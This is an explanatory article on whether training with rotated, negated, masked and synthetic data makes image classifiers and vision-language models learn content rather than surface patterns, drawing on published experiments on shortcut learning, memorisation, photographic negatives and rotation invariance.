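# Training on rotated, negated, masked and synthetic data to make vision and language models robust

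## What would it mean for a model to learn content and not memorised patterns?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples as well as on the originals. An image may be rotated, recoloured or turned into a photographic negative, with light and dark reversed. A text may have words removed, or may state the same facts in different words. Engineers mostly use augmentation to get better accuracy out of a limited dataset. A more ambitious proposal is that it could also address models' tendency to memorise surface patterns, because training on data whose surface keeps changing would force them to learn the content. Synthetic data extends the idea from altered examples to new ones, produced by a program or another model.

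The proposal covers image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class; language models, which produce text; and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Researchers use "memorise" in at least three ways, and a method that reduces one kind of memorisation may not reduce the others.

### Why a good test score is not enough

To build a classifier, developers train on part of a labelled dataset and hold the rest back as a test set. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, contains 60,000 tiny images in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. A classifier's training error is the share of training images it gets wrong. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines its true risk as the probability of misclassifying a new example drawn at random from the same source, which the test set is used to estimate. The generalisation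 gap is the difference between training error and true risk. A classifier has overfitted when its training error is low and the gap is wide.

A deep network can get every training example right and still do well on new ones, a phenomenon Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss as "benign interpolation". A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing general, although statisticians have traditionally read it as a sign of overfitting.

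A good test score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and share their accidental patterns. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. The ordinary test set had the same layout, so all three rules pass it. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the position rule.

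Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

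These classifiers lack robustness, the ability to stay accurate when inputs differ from the training data. But neither had memorised its examples in the everyday sense, since both rules worked on new images from the same source. Each had learned a shortcut, a general rule that relies on the wrong feature. The proposal tends to confuse this failure with memorisation.

### Three meanings of "memorise"

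In one sense, memorising means fitting examples that no rule connects. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones. The networks still fitted the set perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Because random labels are unrelated to what the images show, the networks must have stored which label went with which image.

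For language models, memorisation more often means recitation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions. Under a common one, a researcher gives the model the start of a training passage and counts the rest as memorised if the model reproduces it exactly. A looser test also accepts near copies, up to some number of edits. A counterfactual test compares a model that trained on the passage with one that did not, which helps to separate recall from a correct guess at a predictable sentence. Recitation does not require overfitting. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) points out that large models memorise content even when developers have removed duplicates from the training text on a massive scale.

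The remaining sense matters most for the proposal. A model can reproduce a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it, because it has stored the fact but can retrieve it only through one wording. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right Kentucky town, yet might fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. *Latent learning* (2025) uses a similar test, in which the model must answer "Who taught Aristotle?" after seeing the relation only in the other direction during training.

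Papers use the word "memorisation" differently. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses "factual memorisation" for the desirable case, in which a model answers questions about facts that it saw only in documents. This is close to the opposite of the Lincoln failure. The paper also describes a stylistic kind of memorisation, in which the output copies the formatting and pet phrases of the training text but changes the facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes information about a particular dataset from information about the process that generated it.

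Some content follows no rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, contrast addition, where learning a rule works better than storing a list of sums, with the capital of France, which a model probably just has to store. The English past tense involves both, with a rule for "jumped" and an exception for "went". Learning content must therefore include storing some of it. A workable reading is that a model has learned content when it can use it on inputs, and in wordings, that it did not train on. Memorisation is then a fault when the model fits or reproduces examples without that ability.

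### The proposal, and the loss that expresses it

If every surface feature of the input varies at random while the right answer stays fixed, only the content predicts the answer. Training can then reduce errors only by making the model rely on the content.

The mathematics is short. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the training inputs and y₁, …, yₘ their labels, let f(x; θ) be the model's output when its adjustable numbers are θ, and let ℓ measure how bad an output is. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small:

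L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Augmented training replaces each example's loss by an average over altered copies of it. Write g for an alteration drawn at random from some chosen set, gxᵢ for the altered input, and E for the average over draws:

A(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ E[ ℓ( f(gxᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

The central idea is that g alters the input but leaves the label yᵢ unchanged. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows how developers minimise A(θ) without computing the average. At each training step they take a small batch of examples, draw one random alteration for each, and adjust θ on the altered batch. Over many steps this amounts to training on the average. Developers can also make a fixed number of altered copies of every example in advance, which gives a rougher approximation.

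A model is invariant to an alteration if it gives the same output for an input and its altered version, so that f(gx) = f(x). A model's internal features are equivariant if they change in a predictable way when the input changes. For example, if a cat moves ten pixels to the right and the features that mark its ears move by a corresponding amount, those features are equivariant to shifts. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have this property approximately by construction. The augmented loss rewards invariance in the output but does not build it into the model.

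### Cows, camels and the colour of the ground

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses a common thought experiment in which a network sorts photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape.

Suppose half the photographs show cows, and the classifier uses only two clues from each photograph. The colour of the ground, green or brown, matches the animal 95% of the time. The outline, as detected by the classifier, matches 90% of the time. The two clues' errors are independent. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct animal. A colour rule that always gives 95% probability to the animal suggested by the ground therefore has a loss of about 0.05 when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. An outline rule gives 90% probability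 to the animal suggested by the outline.

We can now recolour the ground at random, green or brown with equal chance, and keep the labels. The last column of the table shows results on a harder test, using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on brown ground and 95% of the camels on green.

| Rule | Ordinary photographs | Ground randomly recoloured | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground colour | 95% right, loss 0.20 | 50% right, loss 1.52 | 5% right, loss 2.85 |
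| Outline | 90% right, loss 0.33 | 90% right, loss 0.33 | 90% right, loss 0.33 |

On the ordinary photographs the colour rule has the lower loss, so training favours it. A classifier that weighs both clues correctly still follows the colour whenever they disagree, because the colour gives odds of 19 to 1 and the outline only 9 to 1. After recolouring, the colour carries no information and the classifier has to rely on the outline. This lowers its accuracy by five points on ordinary photographs and raises it by 85 on the reversed ones. Whether that is better overall depends on which photographs the classifier will be used on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past. If cows kept appearing on grass as often as before, the colour rule would be the better one.

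### Two assumptions

The proposal needs the alteration to be label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Recolouring the ground meets this condition, but recolouring the whole photograph is less safe, because an animal's coat may help to identify it. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, mention handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation makes a 6 look like a 9, so training on the rotated image teaches the model a wrong answer. They also derive a trade-off in which stronger alterations regularise more, meaning that they do more to discourage the model from fitting its examples too closely, but also move the training data further from the data that the model will face.

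The other assumption is that a model trained to ignore some alterations will also ignore ones it was not shown. This holds trivially in the two-clue example, since the ground has only two colours and the classifier sees both. In a real photograph, grass painted brown still has blades, so a network could switch from colour to texture, and nothing in the training prepares it for a cow on snow. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) makes the same point about rotation, noting that training on rotations of up to 10° may not cover larger ones. A more basic problem is that a network that can fit random labels can presumably fit a finite set of altered copies one by one, without learning to ignore the alterations.

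von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give the proposal its most careful formal version. They split the hidden causes of an image into content, which the alteration never touches, and style, which it may change. They prove that a model trained, without labels, to match original and altered views recovers the content and discards the style. The proof needs every style factor to have some chance of changing, along with smoothness conditions and, in effect, unlimited data. That is encouraging about the logic and rather sobering about the practice, since von Kügelgen and colleagues also report that it can be hard to design image alterations that leave chosen factors alone.

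Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, acknowledge both assumptions. The ideal experiment would move real cows into real deserts, and recolouring only simulates it. Developers usually cannot check that they have varied every misleading feature, and they may damage useful ones. Ilse and colleagues argue that augmentation can still help if it weakens the misleading feature more than the useful one, which seems the right standard. Replacing the whole background varies more features at once. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, cut out the animal, fill the hole it leaves, and paste animals onto backgrounds drawn at random. This breaks the link between cows and blades of grass, but the model won't see cows on snow unless some photograph in the collection has snow in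 it.

### Altering, hiding and generating

In the examples so far, each input has a separate label, but language models mostly train without one. Their text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in next-token prediction the model learns to give a high probability to each token given the ones before it. Because the tokens serve as both inputs and answers, rewording a passage changes both. A "label-preserving" change to text therefore has to preserve the facts the passage states, which is harder to check than whether an altered image still shows a cow.

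Masking hides part of an input during training, such as some words of a sentence or some patches of an image. Usually the model must restore the hidden part, in the hope that this forces it to learn something about the rest. Developers of image classifiers also grey out a square of the picture and keep the label, which trains the model to give the same answer despite the change, as other label-preserving alterations do. The risk is that the hidden part contains the evidence needed to identify the label.

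A cloze sentence, the pencil-and-paper counterpart of masking, has a word or phrase removed for the reader or model to supply. Wilson Taylor introduced the term in 1953 for a measure of readability. Taylor (1957), in *"Cloze" readability scores as indices of individual differences in comprehension and aptitude*, scores a passage by the number of deleted words that readers guess correctly. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for seeing a broken circle as a whole one. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's 1953 paper, stresses that the deletions were random, whereas an examiner picks blanks to test particular points. A random blank may well fall on "of", which a reader can fill in from grammar alone, while an examiner would remove a fact such as Lincoln's birthplace.

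Generating new inputs gives the most control over their surface features but the weakest guarantee that their labels or content are correct. An altered photograph keeps the label of the original, whereas an image generated to show a camel may not show one, and a generated paragraph may contain factual errors.

Rewriting falls between altering data and generating it, because a model puts a real passage into new words. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, cropping, flipping and masking push a model towards general features and away from pure memorisation, while rewriting helps a model memorise facts in a form it can use later.

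## Can image models recognise photographic negatives, and does training on them help?

A photographic negative is an appealing test of whether a model has learned content, because it changes nearly every pixel but leaves every outline in place. A pixel with brightness x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), becomes 1 − x. In colour images, the rule applies separately to the red, green and blue values, so pure red becomes cyan and pure blue becomes yellow. People can read a road sign in a negative without much trouble, and a model that had learned the sign's shape should also be able to.

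### The 2017 experiment

Hosseini and Poovendran (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*, trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. They posted a first version in March 2017 and a fuller one, with two more authors, in August. The August experiments used LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, and small versions of VGG, a convolutional network with many layers of small filters. The training pictures came from MNIST (70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a German collection of about 52,000 photographs showing 43 kinds of traffic sign.

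The networks' accuracy fell from 99.21% on regular MNIST digits to 34.65% on negatives, and from 98.54% to 12.66% on colour traffic signs. Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and about 2% on the signs, so the networks retained some ability to recognise negatives, but not much. Ten human participants scored 98.48% on regular images and 97.31% on negatives.

The CIFAR-10 networks did better on negatives, probably because their training pictures are more varied. MNIST digits are always light strokes on black, and a given traffic sign always has the same colours. CIFAR-10 has white cars and black cars, pale cats and dark cats, on many different backgrounds, so a network gets some practice with both polarities (light on dark and dark on light) from ordinary data. This protection is only partial. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) repeated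 the test with a VGG-style network, which got 82.8% of regular CIFAR-10 images right and 32.7% of negatives.

Hosseini and Poovendran also tried two changes to the training. Adding shifted and mirror-reflected digits cut accuracy on negatives to 12.38%. Fine-tuning the trained network on negatives alone raised its accuracy on negatives but lowered it on regular images.

Both results are imperfect tests of augmentation. Reflection does not preserve a digit's label, since a mirrored 2 or 7 is not a valid digit, so the network was trained partly on examples with doubtful labels. Fine-tuning on negatives alone leaves out the regular images, which augmentation would have kept, and networks trained on only one kind of input often get worse at the kind they trained on earlier. Hosseini and Poovendran accept that training on a particular alteration can give high accuracy on that alteration, but they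 object that nobody can collect examples of every change a model might encounter.

### What a negative does to a filter

The failure has a fairly simple mechanical cause. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, or filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results. If w stands for the weights and x for the patch of pixels, the response is w·x. On the negative it is

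w·(1 − x) = Σw − w·x

where Σw is the sum of the weights. An edge filter compares one side of a patch with the other, so its positive and negative weights cancel and Σw is about zero. Its response to the negative is then −w·x, which has the same size and the opposite sign.

A 3×3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds to vertical edges. If the left column of pixels has brightness 0.2 and the right column 0.9, the response is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. In the negative, the two columns become 0.8 and 0.1, and the response is 3 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.1. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit that detected the original edge therefore outputs 0 for the negative, even though the edge is just as sharp and in the same place.

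The layer keeps the information if it also has a filter with all the signs swapped, which outputs 0 on the original and 2.1 on the negative. But the edge then reaches the next layer through a different unit, and nothing in training has pushed the next layer to treat the two units alike.

Negation causes a further problem for filters whose weights do not sum to zero, especially on MNIST, where most of each image is black background. A black patch is all zeros, so the filter's response w·x is 0 whatever its weights are. In the negative, the same patch is all ones and the response is Σw, so the filter produces a constant nonzero response across the whole background.

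Le and Kayal prove that no single standard unit can detect an edge regardless of its colours. The contrast across an edge may be strongly positive or strongly negative, while random noise gives a contrast near zero. A single unit can set only one cut-off, so it cannot accept both strongly positive and strongly negative contrasts and still reject those near zero. One unit trained to tell edges of random colours from noise stayed at about 50% accuracy, while a small network with three filters and an output layer reached 99.9%.

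A network with several layers can therefore detect edges whatever their colours, but it may not learn to. In a VGG-16 network pretrained on photographs, the best units in the second layer distinguished edges from noise at most 63% of the time. From the third layer on, Le and Kayal usually found a unit that did so more than 85% of the time for a given edge angle.

### Building the symmetry in

Le and Kayal then designed a unit that responds identically to an edge and its negative. It subtracts the average brightness of the patch, applies the same filter to the red, green and blue values, and adds up the absolute values of the three responses. Taking the negative only flips the sign of each response, which the absolute value removes. They compared this with augmentation that randomly shifted the colours of the training pictures but did not include negatives.

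| VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 | Regular images | Negatives | Colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| With edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| With colour-shift augmentation | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| With both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |

Augmentation did best on the alteration it had practised and helped only partly with negatives. The edge units nearly closed the gap on negatives, at a cost of five points on regular images, and most of that cost disappeared when Le and Kayal used both methods. (By their own measurements the edge units gave practically identical output for a CIFAR-10 image and its negative, so the remaining gap of about one point in the second row is hard to explain.)

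Le and Kayal also looked at what augmentation had changed inside the network. Early units became better at distinguishing edges from noise, but their response to an edge still varied with its colours about as much as before. Le and Kayal infer that the later layers had learned to cope with that variation, and that augmentation may improve accuracy without improving a network's grasp of abstract concepts. Their evidence comes from small artificial patches and the early layers of modest networks, so it is suggestive at best. Still, this is one of the few tests of whether augmentation has the proposed effect, and they found that it mostly did not.

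Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, tried a different approach, based on the retina. Some retinal cells respond to a light spot with a darker surround, and others to a dark spot with a lighter surround. Babaiee and colleagues added fixed filters of both kinds near the start of a network and trained it on ordinary digits. Their plain network got 29.0% of inverted MNIST digits right, and the network with both kinds of filter got 93.9%. The same design also beat a plain network on ordinary photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 44.4% accuracy against 40.8%.

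### Does failing on negatives show memorisation?

In the March version of *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*, Hosseini and Poovendran tested networks on negatives of the training images and found 6.68% accuracy on digits and 4.39% on greyscale traffic signs. They described this as the level of random guessing and conjectured that the networks memorise their inputs and do not recognise what the pictures mean. By August they claimed only that accuracy is much lower on negatives and that networks trained on raw data are poor at recognising meaning.

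The conjecture does not follow from the results. A network that gets 99% of unseen digits right has learned something general about digits. It may also have learned that digits are light strokes on a dark background, as they were in every training example. That would be a shortcut, like the position rule for the stars and moons, rather than memorisation.

Le and Kayal's edge units show why testing a network on negatives can't establish whether it memorised its training pictures or learned a general rule. For a network built on these units, an image and its negative are effectively the same input, so it could store every training picture individually and still recognise their negatives. The test measures whether a network's features stay the same when light and dark are swapped, and a network that has learned a good rule for ordinary pictures can still fail it.

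Accuracy on negatives also varies a good deal between fairly similar networks. An informal replication in 2017 rebuilt the March network as closely as its published description allowed and got about 48% of negative test digits right, compared with 6.68% from March, 34.65% from August and 29.0% from Babaiee and colleagues' plain network. This spread suggests that the exact figure doesn't mean much. Ordinary MNIST training never penalises a network for misreading a dark digit on white, so small differences in design or in the random starting weights can presumably change the score a lot.

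The replication also tested replacing x with −x, which keeps the black background at zero and reverses the sign of every filter's response, whatever the filter's weights sum to. Accuracy fell to about 13%, close to guessing, which fits the filter arithmetic.

The networks in the 2017 paper were tiny by current standards, but larger ones can have the same problem. Le and Kayal also trained the deeper ResNet-18 on a 200-class set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy fell from 52.4% on regular images to 11.6% on negatives.

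Hosseini and Poovendran's claim that people can do something these networks cannot is better supported. They give the example of a person matching a plain, colourless octagon to the right German sign because no other sign in the set has eight sides. Ordinary training does not reward such reasoning by elimination, because colour and shape together already identify every sign in the training pictures.

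### Monkeys and people are not indifferent to negatives either

A model that responded identically to an image and its negative would not see as people do. In 2025, *Contrast inversion reveals hierarchical asymmetries of contrast processing* compared convolutional networks with recordings from macaque monkeys' brains, using colour images and their inversions. The recordings covered areas from V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage involved in recognising objects.

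In the monkeys, early activity carried little information about polarity, but the amount grew along the pathway and peaked in the inferior temporal cortex. The networks showed nearly the opposite pattern. Information about polarity was strong in their first layer, disappeared in the middle layers and partly returned later. This matches the account of filters above, in which the difficulty with negatives starts at the first layer. The monkey results also suggest that the brain starts with features that tolerate inversion and becomes sensitive to polarity only later, perhaps because polarity helps with some kinds of recognition.

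*Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness* (Zhao, Parde and Tong, 2025) compared how well people and two networks trained on faces could identify ten celebrities from blurred greyscale photographs and their negatives. People's accuracy fell from 97.1% on the photographs to 69.8% on the negatives. The networks' accuracy fell much further, from 96.7% to 24.2%.

The 27-point loss for people is much larger than the one-point loss in the 2017 experiment. Reversing light and dark disrupts the shading and shadows that help people recognise a face, whereas a traffic sign is flat. The negative of a face keeps its correct label but contains less usable evidence for it, so a model trained on such negatives must learn the label without evidence that people rely on.

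### Vision-language models

Recent vision-language models handle negatives much better than the small classifiers did. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven openly available models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 image alterations. They applied 42 alterations at three strengths each. The other seven, including inversion, were either on or off, making 133 settings in total. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level problems in subjects from science to the humanities. The main results are averages over nine models that answered directly, without a separate reasoning step.

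| Alteration | Accuracy lost on MMBench (points) | Accuracy lost on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

The nine models averaged about 88% on unaltered MMBench pictures, so inversion leaves them at roughly 78%. Saxena and colleagues class a loss above ten points as catastrophic, which seems too strong given that LeNet-5 lost 65 points on digits. The two losses are only roughly comparable, though, because the models can answer over 41% of MMBench questions without a picture.

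Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on absolute colour relationships and reasoning does not, because inversion lowers accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench and only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Their own figures weaken this inference. Having the picture adds 46.7 points to accuracy on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models have much less to lose on MMMU-Pro. Inversion removes about 22% of the picture's contribution on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, which is a less than twofold difference, compared with about sevenfold in the raw figures.

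The test also marks some correct answers wrong, because the researchers altered the pictures but kept the original questions and answers. If a question asks for the colour of a car and the original answer is "red", a model that correctly answers "cyan" for the inverted picture loses the point. Some of the 10.1 points must come from questions like this.

Like inversion, swapping the red, green and blue channels spoils many questions about colour, but it leaves light areas light and dark areas mostly dark. The swap lowers the score by 3.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much of inversion's drop comes from colour questions. The other seven or so points presumably have more to do with reversing light and dark, although some may also come from colour questions, because inversion turns white objects black and the swap does not.

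The same caution applies to the flips. Of the 42 graded alterations at full strength, only harsh resampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur lowered MMBench scores more than turning the pictures upside down. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models have strong expectations about which way up things are. That is plausible, but a vertical flip also changes the answer to any question about what is above what, and it makes writing hard to read. The horizontal flip lowered the score by 6.9 points, even though a mirrored street scene looks natural. Reversed text and questions about left and right probably explain much of that drop.

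Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers add flips, blurs and distortions to the training of such models. But if a question depends on left and right, flipping the picture without changing the answer would teach the model to confuse the two. Developers would have to rewrite those answers or leave the questions out.

The strongest current models may do better than these results. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests how well models describe altered scientific figures, and it includes larger commercial systems such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. On average across its eight models, noise made almost no difference, low contrast lowered scores by four to seven points out of 100, and rotation lowered them by 19.4. The best models can therefore probably cope with simple changes of tone, but inversion is a more drastic change than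 low contrast, so these results don't establish that they can cope with it too.

### When colour is part of the content

Whether developers should want a model to treat a negative like the original image depends on what the colours mean. Le and Kayal argue that shape is more fundamental than colour, since a car is a car in any colour and people with total colour blindness can recognise everyday objects. They suspect that ordinary networks rely on clues such as green for frogs and deer or blue for ships and aeroplanes. Such clues are useful while they stay reliable, just as grass can help a model recognise cows. The edge units are probably less accurate on regular images because they ignore these colour clues.

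In other tasks, the answer depends on colour. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected questions of this kind in *COLORBENCH*, including some about reading test kits and interpreting satellite images. Inverting the picture of a test strip would change its reading, so the original label would no longer be correct.

Liang and colleagues' benchmark also includes a fairer test of robustness. It uses only questions whose answers do not depend on colour, and adds nine recoloured versions of each of 493 pictures, made by shifting the hue of the whole image or of one region. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions. A model with half a billion parameters did so for 38.7% of the pictures, and InternVL2.5-26B, which has 26 billion, for 83.0%. Models also lose credit for pictures they got wrong before any recolouring, so the score mixes robustness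 with general ability. The hue shifts do not reverse light and dark, so the test provides little direct evidence about negatives, but filtering the questions in the same way would fix much of what is wrong with the inversion result on MMBench.

Liang and colleagues found that turning images grey could improve accuracy on optical illusions and pictures of camouflaged animals, where colour misleads. So a model that always ignored colour would gain on some tasks and lose on others, even within one benchmark.

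Google's *Improving Deep Learning Performance with AutoAugment* (2018) describes a program that searches for the combinations of image alterations that help most on a given dataset. The program selected complete colour inversion for photographs of house numbers, but mostly slight colour adjustments for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Google's explanation is that house numbers already appear both light on dark and dark on light, because buildings and number plates use so many different materials. Inverting a white 7 on a dark door gives something close to a black 7 on a pale wall, which is also common. Negatives of house numbers are therefore realistic training examples, and a developer can expect them to help. The case for inverting a photograph of a frog is much weaker, unless the model will have to classify negatives.

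## Does training on rotated images make a model indifferent to orientation?

Tilted pictures are a more common input than photographic negatives because phones, drones and robot arms produce them all the time. Handling rotation can mean any of three abilities. A model may give the same answer at every angle, so that it still labels an upside-down cat "cat". It may identify the angle, for instance by reporting that a photograph is upside down. Or it may predict what an image would show after being rotated, for instance that the number 68 would read as 89 after a half turn.

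Rotation augmentation only trains a model to give the same answer when an image is rotated. It does this fairly well within the angles used in training, but somewhat lowers accuracy on upright images. It does not teach the model to identify the angle of rotation, and could make that harder.

### How rotation augmentation works

In rotation augmentation, a program rotates each training image by a new random angle each time the image is used and keeps its label. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90°, the rotated pixels fall between the original grid positions, so the program computes each new pixel from several old ones. It also has to fill or hide the corners, where the rotated image no longer covers the frame.

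In *Efficient rotation invariance in deep neural networks through artificial mental rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2025) tested this on ImageNet with eight convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them. They masked everything outside a central circle in each picture so that the outline could not reveal the angle. According to the detailed scores in an earlier version with the same title (Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber, 2023), the networks trained on upright pictures got 73.0% of upright pictures right, but only 50.1% on average across all angles. Training on rotated pictures raised that average to 64.0% and made accuracy nearly the same at every angle.

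Training on rotated pictures also made the networks less accurate on upright ones. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, rose from 53.7% to 67.3% on rotated pictures but fell from 76.5% to 69.2% on upright ones. Given this 13.6-point gain and 7.3-point loss, the augmentation raises overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of the pictures the network will classify are rotated.

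Tuggener and colleagues attribute the loss to inefficiency, since the network has to learn what a dog looks like at every angle in the same amount of training. The differences between networks fit this explanation. With augmentation, the large ResNet-152 kept 94% of its upright accuracy on rotated pictures, the small ResNet-18 kept 86%, and the vision transformer, a type of network that tends to need more examples, kept 73%. More training might therefore recover some of the loss.

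A network needs augmentation more when its ordinary training pictures vary less. On Stanford Cars, a dataset for identifying car models, accuracy fell from 86.7% on upright pictures to 16.5% across all angles. On Oxford Pet, a dataset of cats and dogs, it fell from 74.1% to 48.3%. Cars are nearly always upright in photographs, whereas pets lie down and turn their heads. This natural variety gives some protection against rotation, as CIFAR-10's mix of light and dark objects did against negatives.

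### Angles the network never saw

The augmented loss contains terms only for the angles the program draws. If the program draws from 0° to 60°, the network's answer at 300° has no effect on the loss, so training does not directly correct it. The network may still handle rotations slightly beyond the range, because a picture rotated by 62° looks much like one rotated by 60°.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with clockwise rotations of up to 60° and tested them on rotations in both directions. One network trained on a mixture of upright pictures and copies rotated by exactly 60°. Another trained at each step on whichever of five angles (0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) gave it the highest loss. A third trained the same way, but with an added penalty proportional to ‖z(x) − z(gx)‖²,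 where z(x) and z(gx) are the network's raw class scores for the original and rotated pictures. This penalty directly encourages the network to give the same output for both.

| Accuracy (%), by clockwise angle | 300° | 330° | 345° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation in training | 22.0 | 38.7 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Upright pictures and 60° copies | 22.3 | 43.2 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
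| Hardest of five angles | 33.8 | 38.4 | 45.7 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Hardest of five angles, with penalty | 40.1 | 48.5 | 67.7 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

The network trained at 0° and 60° did well at both angles, but its accuracy dropped to 59.7% at 30°. Training in 15° steps across that range removed the dip. Outside the range, even the best network got only 40.1% right at 300°, compared with 88.2% at 60°. At 345°, a slight anticlockwise tilt, the network trained on the hardest clockwise angles without the penalty did 19 points worse than one trained without rotated images.

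Wang and colleagues also tested whether networks had become invariant or had only learned the right label for each angle. They made five rotated versions of each MNIST image and counted how many were among its closest neighbours in the network's output, compared with versions of other images of the same digit. The resulting invariance score runs from 0.2 to 1. A network trained on upright digits and 60° copies classified 93.6% of digits correctly even at the worst of the five angles for each, but its invariance score was only 0.58. Training on the hardest angles with the penalty gave 98.8% accuracy and a score of 0.93.

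A network can classify rotated digits correctly while still processing a digit differently depending on its orientation. Similarly, Le and Kayal found that colour-shift augmentation improved accuracy even though the early units still responded differently to different colours. Good accuracy on altered images is therefore not enough to show that augmentation has made a network invariant.

### Building rotation into the network

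Cohen and Welling's 2016 group-equivariant network has its symmetry built in and does not have to learn it. An ordinary convolutional network slides each filter across the image in one orientation, while theirs also uses rotated copies of the filter.

Let w be a filter, x an image patch and R a quarter turn. Turning the filter and the patch together leaves the response unchanged, so (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. The vertical-edge filter from the earlier explanation of negatives gave a response of 2.1 to a patch that was dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter and its three rotated copies give 2.1, 0, −2.1 and 0 on that patch. After the patch makes a quarter turn, they give the same four numbers shifted by one place, 0, 2.1, 0 and −2.1, so the features are equivariant. The largest of the four is 2.1 in both cases, so a layer that keeps only the largest is invariant to quarter turns.

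This works for any image and any weights, even untrained ones. It is exact only for quarter turns, because other angles do not map the pixel grid onto itself. Finer angles need more copies of each filter, and Tuggener and colleagues object that memory use grows in proportion to the number of angles.

Wang and colleagues included a network of this kind in their CIFAR-10 test, but had to use a smaller version because the full-sized one ran about 100 times slower than the others. It classified 58.6% of upright pictures correctly, and 15.1% of those rotated by 60°. This poor result may be weak evidence against the design, because the version they tested was presumably not invariant from input to output. A network that is invariant to quarter turns should score the same at 330° and 60°, which are a quarter turn apart, but this one scored 24.6% and 15.1%. On rotated MNIST, a much easier task, Tuggener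 and colleagues list 97.7% for Cohen and Welling's network and 97.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with rotation augmentation.

### Turning the picture upright first

People seem to handle some rotated objects by turning them in their minds. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two three-dimensional figures had the same shape, and found that the time people took to answer grew linearly with the angle between the figures. Tuggener and colleagues modeled their method, artificial mental rotation, on this process.

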